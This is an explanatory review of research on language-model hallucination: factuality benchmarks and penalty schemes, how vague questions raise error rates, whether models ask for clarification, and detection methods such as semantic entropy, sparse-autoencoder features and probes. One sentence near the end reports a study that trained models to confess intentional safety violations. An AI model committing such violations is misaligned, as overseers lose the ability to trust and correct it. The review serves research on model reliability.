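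OpenAI published a far lower hallucination rate for the same model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that the company's launch post first gave 4.2 percent and, later that day, 2 percent. Part of the difference from 51 percent comes from the denominator, since Astra answered about 19 percent of all AA-Omniscience questions incorrectly. The rest must come from differences in what each test asks and counts.

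Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. No OpenAI model is in the top three for the index, accuracy or hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, but it answers about 22 percent of questions wrongly, compared with about 5 percent for Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, but its index score is at most 46, so it answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly.

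This reverses Anthropic's position in 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) credited its lead to a low hallucination rate and said OpenAI and xAI owed their standing mainly to accuracy. The change had begun by the release of Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on the index and on accuracy but 15th on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic found that the extra answers from Mythos 5.1 did not raise its net score on closed-book questions either, which was slightly below that of Mythos 5.

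Yona and colleagues argue that most improvement in closed-book answering has come from models learning more facts, and much less from models recognizing what they do not know. That fits Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 better than Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-6 Astra. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had simply abstained more often at random, it would have lost right answers along with wrong ones, but it lost almost no right answers. It may, however, have learned new facts that made up for right answers it withheld. Yona and colleagues also conjecture that models cannot separate truth from error perfectly, and the new scores neither confirm nor refute this. Carbon gives no answer, or only a partial one, to about 37% of questions, and its score does not show how many of those it would have answered correctly.

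### The same models without a penalty

AA-Omniscience was unusual in 2025 for pushing models to abstain. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on general factual questions, and nine of the models attempted at least 84 percent of them. The researchers reduced OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions, 119 of which were about the founding of Colombian municipalities, to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates, ambiguous items and wrong reference answers. The researchers also set a range of acceptable answers for many numerical questions and favored questions that leading models got wrong.

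Their main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. It gives some credit for abstaining, but less than AA-Omniscience does. For a model with an F1 of 52, another guess raises the expected score if the guess has more than a 26 percent chance of being right. The last column of the table applies AA-Omniscience's one-point penalty to the same results.

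| Model | Attempted | Right, of all questions | Right, of those attempted | F1 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 39.9 | −19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3 | 2.9 |

GPT-4.1 scores well above Claude Opus 4 on F1 but more than 20 points below it when wrong answers carry a penalty. But Opus 4 was not very good at choosing which questions to decline. It declined almost two-thirds of them and still got nearly half of the rest wrong, about the same selective risk as GPT-5, which declined only 5 percent.

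Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro still guessed on most of the specialist questions it could not answer, which the accuracy figures do not show.

### What short closed-book questions leave out

Lawyers and engineers draft documents, compare sources and apply rules to facts far more often than they answer one-line questions from memory. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether models that do better on short answers also do better on long ones. Artificial Analysis tests legal work separately with Harvey LAB-AA, in which models prepare documents for 120 tasks and get no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination. AA-Omniscience is better suited to measuring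 one part of such work, namely whether a model that lacks a precise fact gives an answer anyway.

Many deployed systems can also search. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so closed-book scores are a poor guide to how often a search-equipped assistant will err on such questions. But these questions suit search unusually well, because each question in the original set came with at least two web pages that supported its answer. A valve rating in a plant's internal manual has no supporting web page. Closed-book scores are still informative when a system does not search or finds nothing useful.

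The way Jackson and colleagues made the questions limits the results too. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States and Britain, which matters especially for law. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, so their wording may favor OpenAI's models.

### How much an error should cost

The one-point penalty for a wrong answer isn't based on a calculation. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point, so that a model answering everything with 50 percent accuracy would score 25 instead of 0. Recalculating four of their 2025 results shows how much the size of the penalty matters.

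| Model | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, has an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent. It ranks below GPT-5 when the penalty for a wrong answer is half a point, above GPT-5 when the penalty is one point, and first among the four models when the penalty is three points. With the three-point penalty, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question.

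The right penalty depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. An engineer who will check every figure anyway loses a few minutes when one is wrong, and may prefer the model that answers the most questions correctly. A lawyer who might put an invented case before a judge needs a much higher penalty, and for that use even a positive score on AA-Omniscience is weak reassurance. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, so each of them can apply a penalty that suits their work.

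## Vague questions and the missing detail

Jackson and colleagues revised or discarded ambiguous questions before they tested any model on AA-Omniscience. People who use a chatbot at work do not filter their questions this way. A lawyer may ask for the deadline to appeal without naming the court, and an engineer may ask for the heating value of a fuel without saying whether they want the higher or the lower one. Such questions are underspecified, or vague, because they leave out a detail that the answer depends on. A false-premise question, by contrast, assumes something untrue, such as a ruling that no court ever made.

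A model can respond to a vague question by asking for the missing detail, or by stating an assumption and then answering. It can also choose an interpretation without saying so, and the reader may then get a fluent answer to a question they did not ask.

### The same question without its subject

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues measured how often each of these happens. They asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once without identifying the person or thing the question was about. The full version of one question was "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" and the vague version was "Of which tribe was this chief?"

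The experiment used the same answer key for both versions of the question. "Apache" therefore counted as correct for the vague version, even if the model had only guessed that the chief was Geronimo. If the model assumed the chief was Sitting Bull and answered "Lakota", that counted as wrong, although Sitting Bull was Lakota. "Wrong" in this experiment therefore covers any answer other than the intended one, not only hallucinations.

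Sadi and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and analysis plan publicly before they scored any answers. They mention no search tool, so the models presumably answered closed-book. The results for every 100 prompts were as follows:

| | Full question | Vague question |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification request or refusal | 1.7 | 33.7 |
| Right answer | 59.9 | 31.8 |
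| Wrong answer | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Coverage | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Of 100 vague prompts, the models answered about 32 correctly and 34 incorrectly, and refused or asked for clarification on the other 34. Their selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, was 34.5/66.3, or 52.0 percent. For full questions it was 38.5/98.3, or 39.1 percent.

The models gave slightly fewer wrong answers to the vague prompts, but the number of right answers fell by almost half. An answer to a vague question is therefore more likely to be wrong.

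Removing the referent also changed which questions the models attempted, so the two selective risks were measured on different sets of questions. A stricter comparison uses only the 469 cases in which the same model answered both versions. In 97 of these, the model was right on the full question and wrong on the vague one, and in 20 the reverse was true. The vague versions therefore produced 77 more errors, a difference of 16 percentage points, which is somewhat larger than the 13-point gap between the overall selective risks.

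The models asked for clarification, or refused, at similar rates but differed in how much the missing detail hurt their answers:

| Model | Asked or refused, vague questions | Selective risk, full | Selective risk, vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
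| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

The figures for how often the models asked for clarification depend on a correction that Sadi and colleagues made before the analysis. Two of them had scored the answers and agreed closely, but both had marked many clarification requests as wrong answers, against their own rules. The team then reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI model and relabelled 247 as abstentions, 238 of them replies to vague prompts. All but one of the abstentions on vague prompts therefore come from the relabelling, and the exception was a reply that ran out of tokens.

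The correction follows the registered rules, and it lowered the models' selective risk on vague questions, which would have been 68 percent if all 238 replies had counted as wrong. The researchers published every changed label beside the original, so others can check their decisions.

### Two separate risks

The models answered 57.4 percent of the specialist questions they attempted wrongly, compared with 34.0 percent of the general ones. The gap was between 21 and 25 points in every model. Combining the paper's figures gives the selective risk for each type of question, with "≈" marking calculated values:

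| | Full question | Vague question |
|---|---|---|
| General | 28.9% | ≈41% |
| Specialist | ≈51% | 67.2% |

Sadi and colleagues found no evidence that a missing referent does more harm in specialist fields, where a model has less knowledge to guess from. Vagueness multiplied the odds of an error by about the same factor for specialist questions as for others (the ratio between the two factors was 0.99). A vague specialist question carries both risks, but neither seems to make the other worse. With only 142 questions, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

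The table also shows a weakness in the main registered hypothesis. It predicted that vague specialist questions would have an error rate at least 15 points higher than full general ones, and the difference was 38 points. But full specialist questions already had an error rate about 22 points higher than full general ones, so the prediction would have come true even if vagueness had no effect. The paired comparison is much better evidence that vagueness matters.

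The specialist gap is hard to interpret because the comparison is largely between one quiz collection and several other tests. Most of the general questions come from the quiz collection, TriviaQA, on which the models were wrong only 18.4 percent of the time when given the full question. Of the 64 specialist questions, 34 come from TruthfulQA, a test designed to trap models into repeating common misconceptions. Another 28 are about clinical knowledge and only two are about law. None of the sources is an engineering test.

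The trap questions do not explain the whole gap. On full questions, the models had a selective risk of 45.3 percent on TruthfulQA and 58.3 percent on clinical knowledge. Some of the clinical errors may come from faulty materials, since 14 of the 142 questions refer to answer options the models never saw ("Which of the following..."). Without those 14, the error rate was 28.6 percent on general questions and 54.5 percent on specialist ones. Vagueness still raised the error rate from 34.1 to 48.8 percent.

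### Hedges as a warning

A wrong guess does less harm if its wording warns the reader. Sadi and colleagues coded the models' unprompted wording, since users seldom ask for a confidence score. They counted an answer as hedged if it contained a phrase such as "I think" or "might", and found no hedge in 75.3 percent of the wrong answers.

Some of those answers did express a little doubt. Sadi and colleagues counted the middle level of the coding scheme as unhedged, but it included words such as "likely" and "generally" as well as plain statements. Only 2.1 percent of wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely". The two raters also had trouble telling the levels apart. They agreed only moderately at first and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and rescoring the wording.

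The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, so a hedge carries a little information about whether an answer is wrong. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, only the wrong answer is hedged about 22 percent of the time, and only the right one about 8 percent. The other 70 percent are ties, nearly all between two unhedged answers. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.57, and the full three-level scale gives 0.56. Both are well below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues give for most published signals.

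A user who discarded every hedged answer in this experiment would have reduced the share of wrong answers only from 44 to 40 percent.

Hedges were no better a sign that a model had guessed the referent. The models hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to vague questions and 22.3 percent of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to vague questions named the assumed referent or said that something was missing. An answer such as "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" would let the user correct the assumption at once.

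The instructions may have contributed to this. Every prompt included the line "Answer the following question accurately and concisely", which favors responses that leave out doubts and assumptions, and perhaps ones that answer rather than ask for clarification. The size of any effect is unknown because there was no second run with a neutral instruction.

### Why more reasoning may not help

Sadi and colleagues also turned reasoning off, or set it to the lowest available level. A model that reasons first might notice that a question doesn't specify what it refers to, though other studies suggest that noticing is not enough.

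Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of problems with a missing premise. They then trained one reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, with rewards for abstaining on such problems. Afterwards, it identified the omission in its written reasoning in 77.8 percent of cases but abstained in only 63.6 percent. When it identified the omission but did not abstain, it assumed something and answered anyway. Requiring the model to decide whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it eliminated most of the difference between the two rates.

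*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their instruction-tuned counterparts under a prompt that warned of possible missing information. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a similar result from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason worsened their abstention by 24 percent on average. Higher reasoning settings might have improved the answers in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, but these results give little reason to expect many more clarification requests.

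### What larger datasets add

An experiment with 142 questions can't show how common vagueness is or how it compares with other sources of error. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 369,837 questions from 13 research datasets, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They call these "real-world queries", although the questions don't come from records of chatbot use.

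The researchers wrote six paraphrases of each question, had GPT-4o answer them all, and compared the answers with a reference. A question was "safe" if none of the six answers counted as hallucinated, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did. A language model also labelled each question for features such as negation, rare words and lack of specificity.

Questions that lacked specificity had 2.38 times the odds of falling into a riskier category, the largest increase for any feature. Complicated clauses came next, at 1.76. Whether a question belonged to a specialist field (domain specificity) had essentially no association with risk, with an odds ratio of 1.003. This is hard to reconcile with the specialist gap in the smaller experiment, and suggests that the gap may come more from the choice of tests than from specialist subjects themselves. Alternatively, GPT-4o's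 training may have covered the specialist material in these datasets well.

Watson and colleagues describe their study as observational. They compared vague questions with specific ones, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Vague questions may be harder, for instance, or may come from datasets with less complete answer keys. The researchers adjusted for the other features they had measured, and the association held when they left out each dataset in turn, but they could not adjust for unmeasured differences. They also had no separate category for replies that ask for clarification.

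Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, also changed the questions, but in the opposite direction from Sadi and colleagues. The question in their title doesn't specify the championship, the year, or what counts as rich. GPT-4o answered "Leicester City", but the answer key has "Manchester City". Using a small language model as a classifier, Huang and colleagues estimated that the share of underspecified questions ranges from 16 percent in TriviaQA to 53 percent in FRAMES, a test of multi-step questions. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right only about 74 percent of the time on questions with known labels.

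They then had one model rewrite the vague questions in full and another answer them. On Natural Questions, a widely used test, GPT-4o's score rose from 37.0 to 57.3 percent. This score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, unlike the F1 of SimpleQA Verified. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's score rose by 7.8 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 1.6.

The rewriting model was given the correct answers because it needed them to identify which interpretation the answer key used. It may therefore have added clues that made a question easier as well as clearer. Huang and colleagues checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a clue can help without repeating words from the answer. They present the gains as an upper bound on what clearer questions could achieve.

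Paired designs such as this one and that of Sadi and colleagues can show that a change in wording caused a change in the answers, since everything else about the question stays the same. However, they show this only for the changes the researchers made, which can produce questions that few people would open a conversation with, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The observational study covers many more kinds of questions but cannot separate the effect of vagueness from that of whatever accompanies it. All three studies agree, so missing details probably do raise error rates, but none gives a rate that would apply to an ordinary user's questions.

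### What specialists leave out

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began by collecting real questions that three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, had asked a research agent. The agent searches repeatedly and writes a report with citations. When the first report disappointed them, the junior researchers reworded their question. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information was most often the scope, such as a period, a place or a population (45 percent), followed by a precise technical term (37 percent).

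Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three research agents. One question was about nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, one agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs. The agent's score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

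Removing all the key details cut scores by an average of 26 to 65 percent, depending on the agent and the test. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly in the two agents that the researchers could check. The reports remained faithful to their sources but answered a different question. When a model can search, a missing detail may therefore lead to an irrelevant answer more than to an invented one, and checking the citations would not reveal the problem.

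Users may omit a decisive detail because they do not know that it matters. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* raises this problem for people who represent themselves in court, and cites a test by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled in omitted information 41.1 percent of the time.

### Whether leading models now ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, provide a baseline by testing ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 575 ambiguous questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When simply asked to answer, they requested clarification in about 5 percent of cases at most, and even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. In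 a RAG system, finding a relevant document can therefore make a model less likely to ask which document the user needs.

GPT-5.4 asks for clarification more often, at least when a question is extremely vague. With search, it asked on 13 to 18 percent of the questions from which Wen and colleagues had removed all the key details. The two agents trained specifically for research almost never asked.

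| Models | Vague material | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Ten older models (Su and Cardie) | Ambiguous factual questions | At most about 5% |
| Five open-weight models (Sadi and colleagues) | Questions without their referent | 32–36%, including refusals |
| GPT-5.4 with search (Wen and colleagues) | Research questions without key details | 13–18% |
| Two research agents (Wen and colleagues) | Research questions without key details | At most 2% |

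These rates do not form a trend, because each study used different questions. "Of which tribe was this chief?" is obviously missing a detail, while "Who played Annie?" reads like a complete question. A model can therefore ask for clarification far more often on the first without being any better at recognizing ambiguity. There is a trend over successive releases for prompts that make no sense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted such prompts at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's models began to challenge more than 70 percent of them.

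On ordinary ambiguous questions, recent leading models still tend to answer before asking what the user means. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 talk to a simulated user who had one meaning in mind and corrected wrong assumptions. On ambiguous factual questions, the models averaged 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, respectively. Only about 31 percent of conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

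Telling a model to ask for clarification can reduce its wrong assumptions but make it repeat itself. When Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to seek clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions fell to 0.28 per conversation, but it repeated itself 1.83 times per conversation. The average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and the share of conversations with neither fault dropped to 25 percent. A more detailed instruction, which the researchers refined using examples of both faults, raised that share to 39 percent.

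Newer models may decline to answer more often without getting better at judging when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test of Arctic science in which eight models could decline to answer. When the right answer was among the options, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol declined 0.2 percent of the time and its Astra model 63 percent. Removing the right answer should have made every model decline far more often, but the rates rose by only 5 percentage points on average. Declining is also less useful than asking the user for the detail needed to answer.

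AI agents that can search still need to ask users what they mean when a request is ambiguous. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a test by Tencent and Tsinghua University in which agents meet ambiguity partway through a search. Their main failing was not asking the user, and searching again often gave worse results than guessing.

Training can change this habit. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when it is worth asking the user a question. The agent asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and it correctly chose whether to ask or proceed for 84 percent of all instructions, including complete ones. The test used general instructions rather than legal or engineering questions, where noticing a missing detail can take specialist knowledge.

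## Telling a fabricated answer from a correct one

A model's wording seldom shows when it is guessing. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, hedges separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only about 0.57. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of a false answer by comparing several answers to the same question or examining the model's internal activity.

### Sampling several answers

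DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and anyone who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong. Full sentences are harder to compare because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore compare the meanings of answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

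Their software first samples ten answers to the same question, letting chance affect the choice of tokens each time. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*,

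semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If a model answers the question about coal coke with 24.8 nine times and 28.0 once, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. If the answers split 4, 3 and 3 among three figures, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 1.09. A system could abstain or run a search whenever the entropy exceeds a set limit.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
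|---|---|
| 24.8 every time | 0 |
| 24.8 nine times, 28.0 once | 0.33 |
| Three figures, split 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 |
| Ten different figures | 2.30 |
| 28.0 every time | 0 |

The last row gets the same score as the first, although every answer in it is wrong, because the calculation never uses the correct figure. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim to detect only "confabulations", which are false answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one attempt and KRAS G12D on another.

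In one test, six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and mathematics, without consulting any sources. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed from the exact wording reached 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.70.

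Grouping answers by meaning requires deciding how much precision matters. In one example, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others. The method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct response. A similar problem could arise with "24.8" and "about 25", which an engineer might or might not regard as the same answer.

Longer answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may simply cover different events. The researchers split each biography written by GPT-4 into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions and measured the entropy of each set. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 to check itself, but it requires many more model runs.

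### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

Sampling uses only the model's answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) instead studied the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

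One feature was active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only for unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, but on average it reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

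Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, an active group of features leads the model to respond that it lacks information, and features for familiar names suppress that group. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When Anthropic's researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model responded that Batkin plays chess.

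The same suppression can happen without any interference if the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper. Suppressing the familiar-name features strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

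A model's training text covers many specialist names only partly. It may mention a leading judge or a reactor manufacturer thousands of times but lack the fact that a lawyer or an engineer asks about. The familiar name could then stop the model from declining to answer, as it should when the fact is missing. This is an inference, because neither team tested legal or engineering names. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

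### Reading errors from internal activity

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that signals errors more generally. The best one they found in a chat version of Gemma separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, that feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation".

A probe is a small classifier that combines many of a model's internal signals. Researchers train it on the signals from answers they have already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it needs only one answer to each question, so it takes much less computation than semantic entropy, but it may learn patterns that hold only for its training questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe worked less well on new kinds of questions.

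Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested how well probes for detecting hallucination work on subjects they weren't trained on. The study covered six subjects, including law, finance and science, and five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the training and test questions came from the same subject, the average AUROC was 0.78 (0.80 for law). When the subjects differed, it fell to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A law firm could therefore expect little help from a probe trained only on trivia.

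The tasks also differed between subjects. The finance questions were about the sentiment of a sentence, and the programming questions were about whether code had a security flaw. Any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. Some of the drop may come from the change of task rather than subject.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of data scored above 0.95 on that kind but transferred to only some of the others, with one scoring about 0.28, well below chance. But probes trained on all the kinds together scored high on every one, so the model's activity contains signals of truth that work across them.

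That result may not carry over to obscure facts. Several of the tests concern lying, and a model that lies can still have the right answer stored, whereas one that invents a heating value may have no right answer for a probe to find.

### The argument that models cannot separate truth from error

Farquhar and colleagues regard their AUROC of 0.79 as a sign that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had suggested, but Yona and colleagues cite it as evidence of a serious weakness. A system that abstains when its confidence is low can remove nearly all false answers without discarding many correct ones only if it gives higher confidence to almost every correct answer than to almost every false one, and an AUROC of 0.79 is far from that.

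Yona and colleagues base their range of 0.70 to 0.85 on other researchers' measurements. These include results for semantic entropy, for GPT-4, which reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and for GPT-4o-mini, which reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

To estimate what such values cost, Yona and colleagues ran a simulation with 25,000 artificial answers, 25 percent of them wrong. They drew confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one leaning high for right answers and one leaning low for wrong ones, and then adjusted the scores so that they were almost perfectly calibrated. The resulting AUROC was 0.71. Raising the cutoff until the error rate fell from 25 to 5 percent discarded 52 percent of the right answers. For every 100 questions, that gives:

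| | Answer everything | Abstain below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 36 |
| Wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 59 |
| Selective risk | 25% | 12% |

The 5 percent is a share of all questions, so a user who receives an answer has a 12 percent chance that it is wrong. With the same two distributions, reducing that 12 percent, the selective risk, to 5 percent would discard about 97 percent of the right answers. The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions near full confidence, which few real systems will match exactly.

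Caution loses far fewer right answers when the signal is better at separating them from wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss of right answers in the first scenario falls from 52 to about 28 percent, and it drops below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher. These percentages are not measurements of any product, and two signals with the same AUROC can lose different shares of right answers at a given error rate. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole trade-off curve.

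Neither the measurements nor the simulation establishes the conjecture that models cannot perfectly separate truth from error. If the conjecture is true, better methods of reading a model's confidence would not solve the problem. As evidence for it, Yona and colleagues cite the poor transfer of probes and an experiment in which Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess misconduct. The models learned to admit intentional safety violations, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations.

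Other researchers think that models represent truth internally but that current probes are too crude to extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that any such representation covers the whole range of obscure facts. They propose that models express uncertainty instead of withholding every uncertain answer.

### Errors that a model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong heating value every time, asking again only makes the figure look more reliable. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*, calling an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer.

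The detectors were tested on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. One version of each test mixed right answers with repeated errors, and another mixed them with varying errors. The table gives the range of AUROC values across models and question sets.

| Signal | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
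| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the same model | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes of the same model and a second one | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy detected repeated errors no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Probes did better but also lost accuracy on these errors. A few probes scored above 0.95 on varying errors, which Yona and colleagues describe as far above the level of any reported method for questions that depend on knowledge. None scored that high on repeated errors, and both kinds occur together in a real system.

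Larger models made fewer errors that varied across samples, but the number of errors that repeated across samples stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes, and a check based on sampling will miss a larger share of those mistakes. The comparison covered Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, so it does not show whether the pattern continues in today's largest models.

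Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". This is true of methods that compare answers but overstated for the probes in the table, which still detected many repeated errors.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) found that the share of repeated errors varies widely between models. They sampled each answer three times and used a looser definition, counting an error as repeated if at least two of the wrong answers matched. For example, one model's answers all stated that Masahito Noto, a football player, plays baseball. Repeated errors made up 16 to 30 percent of hallucinations for Dream and 59 to 77 percent for the other three models.

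Whether an error repeats or varies depends on the model as well as the question. Of 347 questions that both Dream and a similar model, LLaDA, got wrong, 181 produced repeated errors in LLaDA and varying errors in Dream. Only 67 produced repeated errors in both.

Dream and LLaDA are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Darshan and colleagues used signals from those steps within a single answer to separate repeated errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79. This weakens the idea that repeated errors leave no trace in the model, although the signals worked less well on repeated errors than on varying ones.

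### How post-training makes errors more confident

A system that can't detect a repeated error by sampling might still use the model's own probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested this on 22,267 factual questions, comparing five models before and after post-training. They called an answer highly confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 0.95. The last two columns show how often those answers would mislead a user who relied only on them.

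| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Confident answers wrong before | Confident answers wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |

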